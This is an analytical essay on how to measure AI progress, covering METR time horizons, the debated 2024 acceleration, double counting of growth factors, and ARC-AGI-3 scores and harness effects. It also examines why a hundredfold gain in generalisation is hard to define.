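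Measurement error matters most over short periods. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Doubling every two months would mean growing 64-fold in a year. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the change from GPT-5.2's roughly six hours could have been anything from a slight decline to an elevenfold rise. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

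The same uncertainty affects the estimated rate much less over a longer period. Opus 4.6 came out about 35 months after GPT-4, and its interval is consistent with doubling times of about 105 to 164 days over that time. That range is still wide, but it excludes both no growth and growth of 64x a year.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's three doubling times get shorter as the start date gets later, which suggests that progress accelerated. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have accelerated in 2024. If it did, forecasters should ignore the older, slower data.

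The most detailed case for an acceleration comes from Epoch AI, which looked for a bend in the ECI's trend over time. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors.

The bend fit best at April 8, 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. By a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the evidence favoured the bent line over a single straight one by 13.5 to 1. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3x to 3.1x (a 90 percent interval) and the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also found a bend in METR's time horizons, which grew 40 percent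 faster from October 2024.

Epoch links the change to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The timing fits only loosely. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date and a little after the end of the interval. But with only 17 points, the method can't be expected to identify the right month. Epoch also did not test a curve that steepens gradually, which might fit as well as a sudden break.

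Ho and colleagues had used a similar method on an earlier version of the data and found a speed-up of 1.95x, also in April 2024, just short of their 2x threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their detector also raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data where progress never accelerated. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

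The disputed change is large in practice. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores into time horizons. Under that formula, their slope before the break corresponds to horizons growing 3.7x a year, and their slope after it corresponds to 12.7x a year. A hundredfold increase in horizon would take 3.5 years at the first rate and 1.8 years at the second.

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that both graphs bend but suspects that the cause is a change in the tests rather than in the pace of progress. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By his calculation, the new benchmarks separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Epoch's method includes a penalty that shrinks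 such differences, and without it he gets a ratio of about two.

Sharper benchmarks don't necessarily distort the ECI, because Epoch's formula gives each one its own slope. But they can distort it if they also measure something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models gain 0.5 units of general knowledge and 1 unit of reasoning every year. An index that gives knowledge 80 percent of the weight and reasoning the rest rises by 0.6 units a year. If reasoning gets 80 percent of the weight from 2024 on, the index rises by 0.9 units a year, which looks like a 50 percent acceleration even though neither ability is improving faster.

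Lewis thinks something similar happened in METR's data. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single actions, such as choosing the right file, while most of the rest are jobs made up of many actions. A small improvement per action makes a big difference to a whole job, so scores would climb faster once models had mastered the single actions and moved on to the jobs. METR's trend does bend at about that point. If Lewis is right, the two bends don't confirm each other, because both arose when people started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

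He also cites WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, which separates models less sharply and shows no acceleration. A set of mostly recent mathematics benchmarks shows a bend that looks smaller to him than the ECI's, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

The acceleration may still have been real. As Lewis himself says, the pattern also fits the possibility that benchmarks became sharper, the ECI correctly allowed for this, and models did improve faster. His comparison of benchmarks before and after 2024 uses an arbitrary cut-off, and he had to look up some of the release dates. The older benchmarks may also look less sharp because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top on them.

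Researchers could settle the dispute by running models from before and after April 2024 on the same benchmarks, then fitting one trend to the benchmarks from before that date and another to those from after it. A real, general acceleration should bend both trends. If each trend is straight and the bend appears only when the two are joined, Lewis is right. A bend in reasoning tests but not in knowledge tests would mean progress sped up in one area, which an overall index can't show.

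Lewis considered refitting the ECI on subsets of the existing benchmarks but decided against it. The data are already sparse, so removing half of them could hide a real bend. The test therefore needs new results, which will be hard to get. Some old models are no longer available, and each benchmark has to be easy enough for a 2022 model to get some answers right and hard enough for a 2026 model to get some wrong.

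Until someone does this, it seems fair to say that scores on the tests people use have risen faster since 2024. We don't yet know whether the models' underlying abilities have also risen faster. A forecast that relies on the 89-day doubling time assumes either that they have or that METR's tasks are what matters.

### When factors multiply

Forecasters often combine several rates into a larger one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, shows when this works. It uses two kinds of efficiency. Hardware efficiency *H* is the computation that a dollar of chips provides in a year, and software efficiency *S* is the amount of effective compute that each unit of raw computation is worth. Effective compute is then

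spending × *H* × *S*

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar and by effective FLOP per FLOP gives effective FLOP. Each factor covers something the others leave out, so their gains multiply. A developer who spends 3 times as much on chips that provide 1.35 times as many FLOP per dollar, with algorithms 3 times as efficient, gets about 12 times the effective compute.

In *GATE*, better algorithms make every chip more productive, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. Very large orders also raise the cost of each additional unit of compute because the supply chain can't expand fast enough, so spending 100 times as much buys less than 100 times the compute.

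*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies growth of 4.5x a year in training compute by 3x a year for better algorithms to get more than 10x a year. These figures can be multiplied because the first measures growth in raw computation and the second measures growth in what each unit of it achieves. Multiplying by another 1.35x for better chips would count the chips twice, because growth in training compute already reflects both higher spending and better chips.

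Double counting is easy to miss when measuring progress by falling prices. The price of a fixed level of performance falls because algorithms need less computation, computation gets cheaper, and sometimes sellers accept lower profits. Suppose that price falls 10x a year. Someone who multiplies this by 1.35x for hardware and 3x for algorithms gets about 40x a year and expects a hundredfold gain in 15 months. But the 10x already includes both, so a hundredfold gain would take two years.

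*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* may contain a milder case. It estimates that the number of AI workers could grow 25x a year by multiplying a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed ability by 2.5x growth in the computing power available to run models. But the main evidence for the tenfold fall is a drop in prices, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 to about $0.04 for a better model. Prices determine how much work a dollar buys, so the tenfold fall should be multiplied by growth in spending. If better chips account for 1.35x of the 2.5x, spending grew about 1.85x, and the number of AI workers would grow 18.5x a year.

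This correction increases the time needed to reach a factor of 100 only from 17 to 19 months. Over ten years, however, an extra 1.35x a year compounds to a 20-fold overestimate. The double count isn't certain, because the paper also supports its tenfold figure with an argument based on effective training compute rather than prices.

Some factors should not be multiplied even though they don't overlap in this way. METR's horizons have grown 17x a year since 2024, and the price of completed tasks has fallen 13x a year, but this doesn't make AI 221 times better each year. The price has fallen for tasks that older models could already do, while the longer horizons come from new models, which often cost more to run, so no single task improves by both factors.

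### A forecast that someone can check

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast is fairly precise because it gives a quantity, a date and a range, but "weeks" would need defining before anyone bet on it. A week can mean 40 working hours or all 168 hours of a calendar week, which is about four times as long.

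Compare that with "AI agents will be 100 times better in three years". One way to make this forecast checkable is to use the horizon of about 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026:

> By February 28, 2029, will METR publish a 50 percent time horizon of at least 1,200 hours for an AI model that the public can use?

The question should use the definition of time horizon that METR publishes with its results, and METR's central estimate, however wide the interval around it. If METR changes its tasks and measures Opus 4.6 again, the threshold should become 100 times the new estimate. Otherwise a change of test could decide the answer. In January 2026, such a change cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half.

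The question also needs a rule for missing data, because 1,200 hours is far beyond the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. If METR has no suitable test by the deadline, the question should be void, because answering "no" would treat the lack of a measurement as a lack of progress.

METR's three doubling times from January 2026 imply different dates for a hundredfold longer horizon. Starting from February 2026, it would arrive in September 2027 at the rate since 2024, in June 2028 at the rate since 2023, and in September 2029 at the rate since 2019, which is six months too late.

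## Why a hundredfold gain in generalisation is hard to define

The measurements so far all come from tasks chosen in advance, but people also want to know how well a system will handle uses that nobody has tried. Generalisation is success on tasks that differ from those a system's developers trained or tuned it on. The claim that "AI will generalise 100 times better" is hard to interpret because generalisation, unlike price or context length, has no accepted unit. The same two models can show a gain of 1.9x, 10x or 100x, depending on what we count.

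### Three kinds of new task

A task can be new to a system in at least three ways:

1. It can be a new example of a known task. A model that has learned to find the due date on invoices gets an invoice it has never seen.
2. It can be a new task in a known field. The same model has to notice that two invoices charge for the same work.
3. It can belong to a new field. The model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, or run a greenhouse.

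A system that does many things doesn't necessarily generalise. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay from late 2025, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but, according to the essay, couldn't play a 58th.

Systems can fail even on new examples of a known task. In the discussion below the essay, its author cites image-recognition models that named objects correctly 99.6 percent of the time in ordinary poses. Accuracy fell to 67.1 percent when the objects were in unusual poses, such as a folding chair turned upside down. The error rate rose 82-fold, while people did equally well in both cases.

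It isn't always clear whether a system faces a new example or a new task. An upside-down chair could be a new example of "name this object" or part of a new task, "recognise objects from strange angles". The more narrowly we describe what a system has learned, the more its successes look like generalisation.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed an influential way to measure generalisation. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knows before it starts (its priors), how much practice it gets (its experience), and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the tasks.

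Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, which he treats as the output of intelligence. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task by giving it unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, even if the system can't generalise. We therefore can't infer much about intelligence from a high chess score unless we also know how much practice and built-in knowledge the system used to reach it.

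*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) restates the definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. It adds that researchers can quantify these terms in different ways. Chollet used algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, so in practical tests researchers count something simpler, such as examples or moves.

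A hundredfold gain can be defined when two systems start with the same priors. If one learns a task from 200 examples and the other from 2, the second uses examples 100 times as efficiently. But successive AI models rarely start with the same priors. Suppose the old model trained on 1 trillion tokens and the new one on 10 trillion. The new model needs a hundredth of the examples to learn the task, but it has had about ten times as much experience in total. Whether it generalises better depends on whether we count the original training as experience.

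The original training can be enormous. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated 971,000 games between people, or 18.5 years of continuous play by the essay's estimate. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, at least a thousand times as much as a professional could play in a lifetime. AlphaStar's practice is easy to count because it was all for one game, but nobody knows how to divide a language model's training text among the thousands of tasks the text may have helped with.

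*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning. But it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, which is enough if the aim is only to measure generalisation.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a firm tests two models on 1,000 uses that are new to both. The older model passes 50 and the newer one passes 500. For the uses that both models failed, the firm then adds worked examples until each model passes. The older model typically needs 200 examples and the newer one needs 2.

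| Quantity | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen uses handled, out of 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 10x |
| Unseen uses failed, out of 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 1.9x |
| Examples needed to learn a failed use | 200 | 2 | 100x |
| Distance from the training data at which performance holds | No agreed unit | No agreed unit | None |

The first quantity can't rise 100-fold in this case, however good the new model is. Like a benchmark score, the share can't exceed 100 percent, so a share that starts at *p* can grow by a factor of at most 1/*p*. The old model's 5 percent can therefore grow at most 20-fold. A hundredfold rise is possible only if the old model's share is 1 percent or less, and test designers can arrange that by choosing hard tasks.

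The failure rate has no such ceiling, but it sets a much higher standard. If the old model failed 950 times in 1,000, a hundredfold improvement would mean that the new model failed at most 9 times in 1,000, on uses that nobody had prepared it for.

The number of examples a model needs comes closest to Chollet's idea, and it matters to a factory that has only three photographs of a rare defect. But a model that already learns from 50 examples can't become 100 times better on this measure, because needing only one example would be a 50-fold gain and needing none gives no finite ratio. Some uses may also be impossible to learn from any number of examples. These would make the average infinite, so the firm would have to report a median.

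When people say that a model generalises "further", they may be picturing distance from the training data. This is easy to measure in special cases, such as the rotated chair, where it could be the angle from the usual pose. That angle has a true zero but can't exceed 180 degrees. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between translating a poem and planning a delivery route, and the size of a gain depends on the measure chosen. If *d* is a valid mathematical distance, so is √*d*, which ranks every task in the same order, but a hundredfold gain in *d* is only a tenfold gain in √*d*.

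### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

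According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about the benchmark, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to discover what these actions do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

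The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The games require only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and some characters pursue goals. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public and only demonstrate the format. Another 55 are used to test companies' models over the internet, and the last 55 are used in a competition with tighter security. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

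The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, and a typical person might well fail some of them.

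For each level that an AI completes, its score is

(*h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent. There is a small, capped bonus for beating them. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

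### From 0.50 to 62.7 percent

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release, 0.50 percent. Six months later, in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The new score is about 125 times the old one, a gain of 2.1 orders of magnitude. The 100 percent ceiling didn't prevent this because the old score was below 1 percent.

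The 62.7 percent score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model its task and carries out its replies. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

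| Comparison | March | September | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 0.50% | 62.7% | 125 |
| Standard harness, from the best score first reported in March | 0.37% | 62.7% | 169 |
| Standard harness, with Astra at low reasoning effort | 0.50% | 17.5% | 35 |
| Provider Adapter in September only | 0.50% | 99.9% | 200 |
| Distance from a perfect score, Standard harness | 99.5 points | 37.3 points | 2.7 |

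The exact factor means little because the starting score was so small. In a game with five levels, the first level, a tutorial, is worth a fifteenth of the game's score. The test has 55 games, so one such level adds 0.12 percentage points. Opus 4.6's entire score was therefore about equal to four tutorial levels played as efficiently as people play them. If its score had been lower by two of those levels, the factor would have been above 240.

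Squaring also makes scores rise faster than efficiency. Without a limit on actions, an AI that needed ten times as many actions as people on every level would score 1 percent. If its successor needed only as many as people, the score would rise 100-fold for a tenfold gain in efficiency. But ARC Prize's published rules stop a run at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level scores at least about 4 percent. Playing the same levels more efficiently could therefore raise a score by a factor of about 25, or 33 with the full bonus. The rest of the 125x must come from levels the March models never finished.

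The result is still good evidence of progress on unfamiliar tasks. In March, leading models could hardly start these games, but by September one leading model could work out the rules and goals of most of them. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even in games it could solve.

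But Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. The run that scored 62.7 percent cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost roughly 37 times as much.

Some of the gain may also come from Astra getting better at reading grids of numbers, which is a narrower skill than learning new rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. The ARC-AGI-3 designers disagree. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 percent with a specially built harness, although it received the game in the same format both times. They conclude that reading the grid was not what held it back. This is fairly weak evidence, because the harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may have helped it read them.

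ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A model that does 125 times better on the games might do only twice as well on the firm's 1,000 uses.

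### Which uses count

The firm's list of uses was arbitrary, and there is no standard one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do.

Averaging over every possible problem is useless for measuring a gain in generalisation. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that all learning methods perform equally well on this average when every problem has equal weight. Any new method would therefore score exactly 1x as well as any old one.

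To measure an overall gain in generalisation, someone has to choose which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on office tasks from 50 to 100 percent and on laboratory tasks from 0.1 to 10 percent. The overall success rate about doubles if office tasks get 90 percent of the weight, but rises about 18-fold if office tasks get 1 percent.

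One reply is that human brains already show what general ability looks like. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who argue that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

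A more practical reply is to publish a weighted list of tasks, as statistical offices do with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. People can dispute the tasks and weights, but they can all calculate the same improvement factor from them. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This avoids testing everything the system can already do, though someone still has to choose the new tasks.

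### Whether a use is really unseen

AI companies seldom disclose all their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a task is new to a model. Data contamination occurs when a model has trained on a test's questions or very similar ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe this happened with the test's two earlier versions. Their prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think showed grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or the colours the digits stand for, but the model's reasoning used the right colours.

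This can happen even if no test question leaks. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this can produce millions of puzzles, enough for a model to have practised something close to almost any question on the test. The same could have happened before Astra's release, since the demonstration games had been public for months.

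The best defence is to keep the test private and make it differ from anything public, as ARC Prize tried to do. A result with this kind of contamination still has some value. A model that has practised on thousands of small games and then masters one with different rules has succeeded at a new task in a known field, though it hasn't shown that it can handle a new field.

### A use is new only once

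Testing models on a new use can make it less new to later models. To test a commercial model, researchers usually have to send the tasks to the developer's servers, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk of leakage. Developers also see the scores and can work on the tasks their models did badly on. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20 percent for years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in six months.

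A ratio is hard to calculate because the old and new models should take the same test, so that their results are comparable, but the test also has to be new to both. If the old model took the test in March, it may no longer be new to a model that takes it in September.

Testers can avoid this problem by writing new tasks after both models are finished, then giving them to both at the same time. This works only while the old model is still available, and each set of tasks can be used for only one comparison. The tasks must also be equally close to both models' training, which testers can't verify.

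### Where to set the pass mark

Many uses have no clear line between success and failure. One manager may accept a summary with a small mistake that another would reject. Suppose the firm's new model succeeds at 500 uses, up from 50 for the old model, by the first manager's standard, but at 200, up from 2, by the second's. The same answers then give a gain of 10x or 100x, depending on the standard.

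A firm can set the pass mark for each use before testing, according to how much harm a mistake would do. It can also publish results for several pass marks, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering one. ARC-AGI-3 avoids an all-or-nothing result by giving partial credit for efficiency, but the choice to square the efficiency score is still a judgement.

### The model or its tools

Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent without any change to the model's training. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 percent even with no reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a 13-fold improvement, but the improvement is 8-fold when both models use the Standard harness.

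Some tools add knowledge of their own. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent in one game but left it at zero in another. Much of the gain in the first game probably came from what the builders knew about that kind of game.

Whether tools should count depends on the claim. Customers buy the model together with its software, so for them it makes sense to test both products as sold. Requiring the tools to predate the tasks can keep the test builders' knowledge out of the result. ARC Prize now reports scores with both harnesses and labels them separately.

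### Predicting results on unseen tasks

Nobody can test every use, but it may be possible to predict the results from what each use requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ADeLe, which rates every question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven scales describe general abilities such as logical reasoning, five describe fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

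The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions, drawn from 20 benchmarks, on several scales. Its ratings mostly agreed with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

This helps explain results that look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3 percent on hard olympiad problems. Its quantitative reasoning ability was level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the olympiad problems often require level 4 or 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that much of the argument over whether AI can reason comes from tests that demand different levels of the same abilities.

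The researchers also trained a separate program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares ADeLe with two programs that work from the text of the question, a fine-tuned Llama model and a simpler program based on word statistics.

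| What was new to the predicting program | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe's advantage is largest on new benchmarks, where predictions matter most. Its probabilities are also fairly reliable there, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. If the firm's 1,000 uses resembled those benchmarks, it could expect to predict the number of passes to within about 40, but would often be wrong about individual uses.

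Performance is harder to predict for models that reason at length. In the study's preprint, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft's *ADeLe* advertises "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on new questions from known tasks, not the share of predictions that were right.

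These tests show how well the program generalises, but they are weaker evidence about the language models, because a benchmark that was new to the program may have been in a language model's training data. ADeLe's scale for unusual questions is meant to allow for this, but because the training data are secret, it relies on GPT-4o's rating of how unusual a question looks.

Zhou and colleagues describe abilities as values on a ratio scale, and level 0 does mean that a question makes no demand. If they are right, one model could in principle have 100 times another's ability. But the accuracy of the predictions doesn't show that level 4 is twice level 2. The predictions come from a random forest, which uses only whether a rating is above or below some threshold. It would make the same predictions if the levels were relabelled 1, 10, 100 and so on, so its accuracy supports only an ordinal scale.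 The ratings also stop at "5 or above". A model with an ability of 4 would need to reach 400 for a hundredfold gain, and nobody has described a question at that level.

### Do current models generalise?

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models have made "no progress" on generalisation. It argues that AI systems fail on unfamiliar problems, which people and even other mammals handle much better. It also argues that AI needs far more examples than people do, citing AlphaStar, and that high benchmark scores hide both weaknesses.

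One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 had matched people on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles give only a few examples of each rule. The essay's author was less impressed after learning how much computation this took, with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The reader pointed out that o3 combined its attempts into a single answer rather than guessing until it was right. GPT-3 probably couldn't have done that with a trillion attempts. The reader also thought that needing a lot of computation was a weaker objection than needing a lot of data, because we don't know how much computation a human brain uses on the same puzzle.

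The author then accepted that AI systems have had some very limited ability to generalise since 2012, and that it has improved. But the author compared this improvement to climbing a tree to get to the Moon, which brings you closer but doesn't help you get there. By this point the two disagreed only about how much models generalise, and neither had a unit for measuring it.

Astra's later result on ARC-AGI-3 makes the claim of "no progress" hard to defend, at least for new tasks in a known field. Its implications for new fields are less clear. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. It said that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

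Astra's success is consistent with that account, because a game gives exact feedback on whether the player has completed a level. A better test would be work where no program can check the answer, such as judging whether a research plan is worth funding. If ARC Prize's account is right, models should improve much more slowly at such work than at games. METR found that models did worse when tasks required judgement, which is some evidence for this but not enough to settle the question.
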